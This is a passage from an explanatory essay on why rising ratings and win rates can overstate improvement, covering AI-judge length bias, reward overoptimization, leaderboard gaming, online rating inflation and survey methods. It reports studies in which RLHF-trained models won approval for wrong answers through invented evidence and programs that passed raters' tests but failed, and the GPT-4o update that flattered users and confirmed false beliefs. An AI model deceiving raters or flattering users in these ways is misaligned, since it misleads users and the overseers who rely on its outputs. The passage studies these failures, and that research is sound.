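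Longer answers can contain more useful information, so a cleaner test is to ask the same model for longer or shorter answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this with AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge, instead of human raters, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Some of the added detail may have been useful, but the model was no more capable.

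Newer AI judges also seem to favor length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI judges rank answers to medical questions. Answers that were twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher in one set of questions and up to 3 places higher in simulated conversations. These comparisons held the question and the judge constant, but did not control for how useful the extra text was.

Confidence seems to affect ratings in a similar way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, verbose or flattering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data.

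### Correcting for length and style

Analysts can estimate and remove the effect of length on the win rate. Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula in which the log-odds of winning depend on the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the difference in length to zero and recalculated the win rate. The baseline model's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% when it was told to be concise to 51.6% when it was told to be detailed.

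The correction raised one version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Some models with very long answers fell 8 places. Open models whose developers had used RLHF lost the most, as one would expect if those developers had, knowingly or not, exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

Dubois and colleagues also report that the correction raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the AI judge favored length more than people did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is right, because Chatbot Arena's voters favored length too.

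LMSYS applied a similar correction, called *style control*, to Chatbot Arena's votes. It adjusts for headers, lists and bold text as well as length. The top three models kept their places, but there were large changes below them:

| Model | Rank before | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

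Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS points out that an answer which explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the formula can't separate a bias towards length from a justified preference for such answers. Suppose that half of the 0.2 for every 100 words in the earlier example reflects useful content. An answer with 300 extra words should then have a gap of 0.3 and a win rate of 57%, whereas the raw win rate is 65% and the corrected one is 50%. If length is the only source of bias and part of its effect is justified, the true win rate lies between the raw and corrected ones. A trend that rises in both is much more convincing than one that rises only in the raw figures.

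A correction for length can also remove too little of the bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a model's corrected AlpacaEval score still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models still have a length bias, years after researchers began trying to remove it.

The features that need correcting also change as models do. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed that newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and they added emoji and sentiment to the site's style control. A formula that worked well for the models of 2024 could therefore miss the main bias in votes on later ones. The right correction also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped using style control by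 default for models that search the web in August 2025, because style affected votes on those models differently.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers can also try to remove the bias during training, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it using a standard reward model, with and without a penalty for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

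The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Once longer answers no longer raised the reward, training seems to have reinforced another feature that the reward model overvalued.

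A company that tracked only length would have concluded that the correction had worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of existing answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved elsewhere, because the difference appears only in answers the model writes after training. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend examining the trained model's answers for changes in length, confidence and flattery, and checking whether those answers are correct.

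### When raters approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues measured how people's judgments changed when RLHF changed a model's answers but the people judging them stayed the same. They used tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after RLHF.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by the model worked, and could write their own tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

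The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
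|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so almost all of the rise in approval was bias drift. An evaluator with only the approval ratings would have reported steady progress.

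The rise in approval can understate how much worse the judgments became. In the first row, approval rose by 6 points, but the share of wrong judgments rose by almost 16, from 42.9% to 58.5%. If correctness stayed about the same, raters must have both approved more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones, and these errors partly offset each other in the approval rate.

The trained model's responses were harder to judge. In the reading task, its responses contained more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. In the programming task, its programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote but failed the full set. The raters did not become careless. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

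Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that RLHF caused the problem because models could earn the reward without being right.

The models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters and are now very old, and the raters had little time. Current models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so the percentages don't apply to them. But current models do work that is harder for people to check, and the experiment gives no reason to think that approval would be a better guide for that work.

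### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward model adds its own error because it imitates raters imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this error grows with training. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its score, the *gold* reward, as the truth. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices.

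They then selected answers by their proxy score. In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. As *n* grew, the proxy score of the chosen answers kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this decline *overoptimization*, and found that the gold score closely followed a simple curve:

gold reward = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

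Here *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from those the model would ordinarily give. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which for best-of-*n* equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number *α* describes the initial gain, and *β* describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.3, the gold reward would develop like this:

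| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Under reinforcement learning, the gold score follows a slightly different curve, which also rises and then falls. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

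Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, and both vary equally. The answers with the highest proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky, and each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score. The proxy exaggerates the improvement but gets its direction right. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse among the answers it scores highest, or its noise must have a more unusual distribution.

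Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Extra training therefore stops helping once the number of comparisons becomes the limit, and adding comparisons raises that limit only slowly. Ignoring the formula's constants, doubling the largest gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion, because the logarithm must quadruple.

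In both experiments, the judge was a model with fixed preferences, and the gap between proxy and gold reward still grew. The curves leave out the errors that Wen and colleagues found, because the gold reward is correct by definition. Ordinary RLHF has both kinds of error, because the reward model can misjudge what raters like and raters can like wrong answers.

### Leaderboards as targets

A high place on a public leaderboard is valuable to a company, so developers have a reason to aim for it. In April 2025, the organizers of Chatbot Arena said that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on their site had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly released version and changed their policies.

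*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for a competitor on the leaderboard.

Publishing only the best of several results exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions tested are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the site's scale, a lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of comparisons. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. With the same noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. If a company tested one version of its previous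 model and 27 of its next, its published score would therefore rise by about 20 points on average even if the new model were no better.

Companies can also train on the kind of prompts that visitors enter. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. The improvement on the site's prompts may be real, but it is a poor measure of general progress.

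Arena says its users have cast more than 82 million votes, but as with the Facebook vaccine survey, a large sample doesn't remove a bias that the voters share.

### When the raters or the prompts change

So far the raters' tastes have stayed fixed, but the raters can change too. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and in May it started counting those votes in its rankings. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. The votes also had two new biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms for both biases to its formula to keep them from affecting the scores, and warned that some scores would shift slightly as it added older votes.

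Other changes in Arena's log affect whose votes count. Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Its video rankings included votes from onlookers in an online community until March 2026, when Arena limited voting to the person who wrote the prompt. Each change may well have improved the rankings, but a model's score from before a change is not directly comparable with a newer model's score from after it unless Arena recalculates the old score.

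Rankings can also mislead when two models were never compared directly. The Bradley-Terry model lets an analyst compare a language model from 2024 with one from 2026 through models that were compared with both, but only if prompts and voters stay similar enough over that period. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had largely disappeared from the comparisons without an announcement, and showed that removing models can make the rankings unreliable.

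There is less evidence about the paid raters who supply data for RLHF. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at people who had scored answers to several similar prompts. The typical rater gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, to more than half of the similar pairs in one widely used dataset and to about a third in another.

Inconsistent choices compress win rates towards 50%, even when they don't favor either model. If a gap of 1 normally gives a 73% win rate, doubling the noise in raters' choices lowers the win rate to 62%, just as halving the gap would. If a company's raters became less consistent from one year to the next, its models would seem to improve more slowly than they did.

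Raters can also change within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed people as they each labeled 200 images. One improved over the first few images, was nearly perfect for a long stretch and then got worse in the second half. The paper picked this person because the changes were so clear, so the case shows that drift happens but not how common it is. Preference data rarely allows a similar check. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the available datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, and often the time, but not the rater's workload or what they had just read.

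### When a rising win rate is good evidence

A rising win rate is the strongest evidence of improvement when raters can easily tell whether an answer is right. Raters who have a correct solution in front of them, or enough time to test a program thoroughly, have less reason to judge an answer by its length or confidence. The trend is also more trustworthy if the developers did not train the model on the same raters' choices, or on a reward model that imitates them. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that the early gains from such training are mostly real, but nobody can tell from the proxy score when actual quality peaks.

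The win rate and the quality of the answers don't always rise and fall together, and separate tests of correctness can show whether they do. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training with a leading reward model raised a language model's scores on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which rely on AI judges, but lowered its scores on two tests of following precise instructions. *Style Outweighs Substance* found more generally that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of how well models behave.

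An analyst can also check whether a known bias is large enough to explain the result. Suppose a new model wins 70% of comparisons with the old one, and its answers are 100 words longer. A 70% win rate is a gap of 0.85 in log-odds. If 100 extra words add 0.2, as in the earlier example, length explains less than a quarter of the gap, and the new model would still win about 66% of comparisons at equal length. The answers would have to be more than 400 words longer for length to explain the entire result. The same calculation for confidence or flattery requires an estimate of how much raters reward it, and those estimates are much harder to find than the one for length.

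## Satisfaction scores when someone gains from a high rating

Many satisfaction scores affect the person being rated. After a poor rating, a freelancer loses work and a shop assistant may lose a bonus. Both have a reason to ask for a high score, and customers who know the consequences have a reason to give one.

These incentives would barely distort a trend if they raised every score by the same amount each year, but the pressure to rate highly can grow as ratings rise. Suppose most drivers on a ride-hailing app average 4.2 stars. A passenger who found a trip mediocre can give 4 stars without hurting the driver much. If passengers become more generous and the typical average rises to 4.8, the same 4 stars will make the driver look bad. A considerate passenger will then give 5, which raises the average again. Scores rise even though the trips are no better and this passenger is no more considerate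 than before.

### Rising ratings in an online labor market

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each job, the employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

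Some of this increase could be real, because the workers may have improved or the site may have become better at matching them with employers. To find out, Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings with two other measures of employers' opinions that mattered less to a worker's prospects.

For a time, the site also privately asked employers whether they would hire the worker again, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave 3 stars or less. Of those who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28% publicly gave more than 4 stars. Hardly anyone did the opposite and praised a worker in private but not in public. The site later replaced this question with a numerical one, and over the next nine months the private scores fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose slightly.

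The other sign was the wording of employers' written reviews. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted from the wording reached only 4.25. They attribute the difference, about 68% of the rise, to lower standards, which they call *reputation inflation*.

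They regard 68% as a minimum because written praise may have become inflated too. But the method could also overestimate inflation. Words are an imperfect guide to satisfaction, so the model's predictions will tend to stay too close to the early average, which is a form of compression. If the predictions captured only half of the real improvement, satisfaction would account for 0.58 stars of the 0.90-star rise, and lower standards for only about 36% of it. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed 35% to 45% or more of the rise to inflation, and the version published in 2022 attributes "much of" it to inflation.

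Employers' standards almost certainly fell, though exactly how much of the rise in ratings this explains is uncertain. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Ratings rose among both new and experienced employers, so a growing share of experienced ones can't explain the trend.

### Fear and guilt

Employers might avoid low ratings because they fear retaliation or because they don't want to harm the worker. The site prevented the simplest kind of retaliation by revealing the employer's and the worker's ratings of each other at the same time. But workers could still complain or refuse to work for the employer again.

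In March 2015, the site began to publish each worker's average private score, which helped to separate the two motives. It updated the average only after every five new ratings, so workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Employers who feared only retaliation therefore had no reason to change their answers. But the private scores began to rise at once, while the wording of the reviews hardly changed. Relative to the scores predicted from the wording, the private scores rose by an average of 0.13 points out of 10. The rise was about as large when Filippas and colleagues compared each employer's ratings before and after the change, so a different mix of employers can't explain it.

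The effect was small but grew over time, from about 0.07 points at first to 0.2 after a year in the analysis that allows for gradual change. Filippas and colleagues conclude that guilt explains much of employers' reluctance to give bad scores. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that workers began telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

They also describe the choice mathematically, in a model with only good and bad ratings. An employer who has received bad work gives a good rating anyway if

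*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*

Here *b* is the value the employer places on honesty, Δ*w* is the pay the worker would lose from a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss the employer feels, through guilt or fear.

How much a worker loses from a bad rating depends on how honestly other employers rate. Suppose half of the workers succeed at 80% of their jobs and the other half at 20%, and employers pay according to the chance of success implied by a worker's last rating. If everyone rates honestly, that chance is 68% after a good rating and 32% after a bad one, a gap of 36 points. If almost everyone gives good ratings regardless of the work, a good rating implies a chance of only about 50%, but a rare bad one still implies 32%. The gap shrinks to 18 points, so a bad rating does less harm, and rating inflation should eventually level off.

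On a five-star scale, the upward pressure on ratings may last longer because the meaning of each score can change. As 5 stars becomes normal, a 4-star rating starts to do as much harm as a 2-star rating once did.

The model also implies that inflation should be mild where a low score hurts nobody the rater has dealt with, as with films or household products. Filippas and colleagues cite consistent evidence from Amazon, where average product ratings tend to fall over time. One reason is that the people who value a product most are often the first to buy it, so the composition of raters changes.

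### When nearly everyone gives five stars

Once the average rating has reached 4.85 on a scale that stops at 5, it can rise by only another 0.15 points, however much the work improves. In early 2007, the average could still have risen by 1.26 points.

When the average rating is near the maximum, its trend depends almost entirely on the least happy customers. Suppose nine out of ten customers give a service 5 stars and the tenth gives it 3, for an average of 4.8. If the service improves from good to superb for the nine, the average stays at 4.8. Now suppose the service gets slightly worse for the nine, but they still give it 5. If the company fixes the tenth customer's problem and that customer also gives it 5, the average rises to 5.0 even though most customers are worse off.

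A ceiling on ratings also hides falling standards among customers, because someone who already gives 5 stars can't give a higher rating. A flat score of 4.9 could therefore reflect better service, more lenient customers, or no change. Filippas and colleagues point out that no statistical correction can recover the information lost when ratings bunch at the top.

When most ratings are near the top of the scale, it is also harder to tell people apart. *Crowd Guilds* (2016) studied websites where people do small paid tasks. With ordinary feedback, workers whose measured accuracy differed had similar average ratings. When workers organized into groups that assessed one another, they gave fewer high ratings, and the ratings were correlated with the rated workers' accuracy.

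Inflated ratings can still be useful for choosing a seller, because the rare complaints are very informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. But this finding is about differences between sellers, so it doesn't show whether sellers in general have improved.

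### Scores tied to staff pay

Companies often measure customer satisfaction with the *Net Promoter Score*. Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less.

The cutoffs make the score easy to change. If an employee persuades ten customers out of a hundred to give a 9 instead of an 8, the Net Promoter Score rises by 10 points, although the average answer rises by only 0.1. Choosing who receives the survey can have an even larger effect. If 60 customers would answer 9 and 40 would answer 5, the score is 20. If staff don't survey 20 of the customers who would answer 5, the score rises to 50.

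Companies that advise on these surveys acknowledge the problem. Ipsos' *Gaming the Score* (2026) describes *survey gaming*, in which employees interfere with the collection of feedback to raise their scores. *10s Are Good*, from Bain, a consultancy that promotes the Net Promoter Score, describes workers who beg customers for a 10, and calls linking front-line pay to the score the first mistake. Some companies count only the highest answer. According to Bain's *Dangers of Linking Pay to Customer Feedback*, Enterprise Rent-A-Car's index is the share of customers who say they are completely satisfied. If pay depended on such an index, an employee would gain by asking a contented customer to tick the top box but not by calming an angry one.

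The labor-market study is stronger evidence than these warnings because it includes scores from before and after the stakes changed. By then, the private question was also about how likely the employer was to recommend the worker. If employers gave higher answers once the scores could affect a stranger's future work, customers probably do the same for a shop assistant whose bonus is at risk, even in an anonymous survey.

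A bonus scheme that stays the same may distort a trend less than one introduced between two surveys, which could make scores jump suddenly. But if managers set each year's target slightly above the previous year's result, the pressure to raise scores will grow every year.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The company began restoring an earlier version on April 28 because the update was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

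Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI could judge their reactions from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they used the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later said this was "the wrong call".

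OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to train the update. It believes that this new signal and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user test was a poor check on the training because it could reward the same flattery. Reward models trained on paid raters' choices have the same problem.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

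In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people eventually realize that an answer was bad, but they don't always. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the AI could distort people's beliefs or take over their judgments and decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, most still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. Conversations with a potential for such harm also received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

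### How people rate flattering chatbots

Experiments can show whether flattery itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most observers thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI's reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

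In both experiments, people who received the sycophantic replies rated the quality of those replies 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use the model again. They also trusted it 6% to 9% more. But they were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

The comparison in the second experiment was rather extreme, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The result shows that people prefer agreement to condemnation, but they might not prefer agreement to a balanced answer.

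Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a fairer alternative. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a separate test without participants, they measured how often each version gave the correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

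| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accurate version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | – |
| No special instructions | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.52 |

A company that replaced the accurate version with the ordinary one would see satisfaction rise by more than half a point, while the model became much easier to talk out of a correct answer. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality across versions, so higher satisfaction does not necessarily mean better results.

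Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so they can't tell whether users would prefer the less accurate answers if they saw both. The accurate version may also have lost points for its tone rather than its disagreement.

The table also suggests that flattery has a limited effect on ratings, since neither sycophantic version scored higher than the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that perceived quality rose as replies went from critical to neutral or supportive, but fell once flattery became excessive. A rise in satisfaction is therefore most suspect when a blunt model has become moderately agreeable. Further flattery could lower the score, so the bias may grow and then shrink.

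Ratings can also change without any change in a chatbot's effect on people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this for labels that warn users about flattery. If a company added such a label between two surveys, a fall in the chatbot's ratings would not mean that it had become worse or that users had become better protected.

### Satisfaction and what customers do next

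Satisfaction scores do predict behavior in some settings. Kaiser and Oswald found that people who reported less satisfaction with their job, partner or neighborhood were more likely to leave. But these people were answering general surveys, which their employers and partners presumably never saw.

The evidence on sales is less encouraging. In *The Net Promoter Score (NPS) Fails to Predict Revenue Growth*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that a company's score forecasts its revenue growth. This doesn't prove that the scores misrepresent satisfaction, because revenue also depends on things like prices and competitors.

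Even a score that predicts behavior well can have a misleading trend, just as a high correlation couldn't show whether reported working hours were right on average. If every customer rated a company 0.1 points higher each year without being any happier, customers who gave high scores would still stay longer than those who gave low ones, but the rising average would wrongly suggest that satisfaction had improved.

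With chatbots, repeat use is also a doubtful sign of quality. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants were more willing to return to the model that had made them less willing to apologize. The online essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that if a company releases only updates that keep users coming back, it is in effect training its model to retain them. If ratings and repeat use rise together, flattery could be causing both.

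### Making the scores more trustworthy

Until March 2015, the labor market's private question met most of the conditions for a usable trend. A bad answer did the worker little harm, and the question came from the site rather than the worker. A company can do something similar by having an outside firm survey randomly chosen customers, hiding individual scores from managers and not using those scores to set pay. Customers also have to know about these rules, because someone who believes a low score will cost an employee a bonus will take that into account when answering.

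A rating system can also give employers a reason to rate honestly. In *Boomerang*, Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) tested a system that gave highly rated workers earlier access to the same employer's future tasks, so an employer who overrated a poor worker was more likely to get that worker again. Ratings moved closer to employers' private opinions.

The scale also needs room for scores to rise, since even the labor market's private scores averaged more than 9 out of 10. A company could make "as expected" the middle answer and offer several better answers, although customers' expectations may rise as the service improves. Filippas and colleagues warn that adding higher scores to an inflated scale helps only temporarily, so the stakes must also stay low.

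The conditions under which people give ratings have to be the same at both dates. Employers in the labor market were far more critical in private than in public. If a company made its survey private between one year and the next, satisfaction could appear to collapse only because people answered more candidly.

A thumbs-up for a chatbot is already private, and the user has little reason to feel guilty about withholding it. But if developers train on these ratings or use them to choose which version to release, even ratings from a new group of users are a weak check, because those users probably enjoy being agreed with for the same reasons as the first group. A rising approval rate is more convincing if the model still corrects users as often as before when they are wrong.

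## How to test whether a bias has stayed constant

Self-reports alone can't show whether their bias has changed, because a rise in the true value and a rise in exaggeration produce the same numbers. Testing whether the bias has stayed constant requires extra information, such as a direct measurement, an additional question or a record of how much the bias has changed in the past, and the most conclusive test is the most expensive.

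### Measure the truth at two dates

At each of the two dates, the analyst picks a random group of respondents as a validation sample, measures the true value for each, and subtracts it from their answer. The average difference is the bias at that date, and the change in bias between the dates is the drift. Doing this only once, as METR did in its early-2025 trial, measures the bias but not its drift.

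Two measurements can still be too imprecise to help. Suppose people's errors in estimating their gain from AI have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and a company validates 50 people each year. The margin of error for each year's average bias is then about 11 points. The drift is the difference between two such averages, so if the samples are independent, its margin of error is larger:

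1.96 × 40 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 16 points

That margin is narrow enough to test a reported rise from 1.3x to 2x, a 70-point rise in the gain, but too wide to test a rise of 10 points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 490 people at each date. Measuring the same 50 people twice also narrows the margin if their errors persist. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's errors in the two years, it falls to 11 points.

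A company with two samples of 50 might find a drift of 6 points and report that the bias had not changed significantly, even though the same data would also fit a drift of 22 points. *Testing for equivalence of pre trends in Difference in Differences estimation* (2023) warns economists against this mistake and proposes reversing the burden of proof. The analyst first decides how much drift would be tolerable, say 10 points, and accepts the assumption of constant bias only if the data rule out a larger drift. Two independent samples of 50 could never pass this test, because their margin of error is wider than 10 points.

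An analyst can calculate drift by measuring how much the truth changed, even without knowing its level, because drift is the change in reports minus the change in truth. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that could measure such a change for AI tools. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each person spent eight hours of working time making the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Nobody had to work without AI, which many developers had refused to do in METR's late-2025 trial.

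If people doing such tasks reported an uplift of 2x with Opus 4.6 and 4x with Fable 5, their reports would have doubled while their true speed rose 1.8-fold. Their exaggeration would therefore have grown by about 11%. But METR's pilot covered only one task, and a model may help much more with speeding up a script than with the rest of someone's job.

### Ask about something that has not changed

A survey about AI could also ask how much an old tool, such as the company's code search, speeds people up. If the average answer changes while the tool and its use stay the same, the bias has probably changed. METR would like future surveys to ask how much people would have to be paid to give up other productivity tools, and those answers could serve the same purpose.

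Suppose the answer about code search rises from 1.2x to 1.3x while the answer about AI rises from 1.3x to 2x. The analyst could subtract 0.1 from the later AI figure, which gives 1.9x. This assumes the bias grew by the same amount on both questions. If it grew by the same percentage instead, the corrected figure is 1.85x.

A control question works best for detecting general changes, such as respondents becoming more generous about everything. Publicity about AI could inflate answers about AI without affecting those about code search, so a steady control answer doesn't prove that the bias was steady. The true answer to the control question may also change without anyone noticing. For example, if AI agents now do most of the searching, engineers really gain less from the search tool than they used to.

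A chatbot company can use an old model as the control by keeping it unchanged and showing its answers to a small random share of users every month. If the old model's ratings fall, users have become stricter or have started asking harder questions. This control at least concerns AI, but it can't detect bias caused by the new model's own behavior, such as flattery. Anchoring vignettes, which ask respondents to rate fictional people, are also control questions.

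### Keep the question fixed, or ask both versions

The wording, the answer options, their order and the way people respond (by phone or online, for instance) should stay the same. Small differences can change people's answers even when the survey's designers don't expect them to. METR intended two of its questions about the value of people's work to get roughly equivalent answers, but the same respondents answered them noticeably differently.

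If the question has to change, the company can ask a random half of respondents the old version and the other half the new one. Suppose staff reported 1.3x in the first year. In the second year, those who get the old question report 1.6x and those who get the new one report 2x. Because the company assigned the versions at random, the difference of 0.4 comes from the wording, apart from random error. The rise on the old question is 0.3, whereas comparing the new question's answers with the first year's would have shown a rise of 0.7.

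The split shows the effect of the wording only in the year it was run. To estimate what the new question would have shown in the first year, the analyst must assume that the new wording would have either added the same 0.4, giving 1.7x, or raised answers by the same 25%, giving about 1.63x. Halving the sample also makes each figure about 40% noisier.

A question can change meaning even if its wording stays the same. A programmer may take "AI tools" to mean code completion one year and agents that write whole programs two years later. If the survey has several questions on the same subject, tests of measurement invariance may reveal such a shift.

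### Follow the same people, and reweight for those who leave

Asking the same people each time keeps the mix of respondents constant only if they all keep answering. Suppose 200 people answer in the first year, half of them AI enthusiasts and half skeptics. If more skeptics than enthusiasts then drop out, enthusiasts will make up more than half of the remaining respondents.

| | Answers, first year | Average report | Answers, second year | Average report |
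|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 100 | 1.6x | 80 | 2.0x |
| Skeptics | 100 | 1.2x | 40 | 1.4x |
| Everyone who answered | 200 | 1.4x | 120 | 1.8x |

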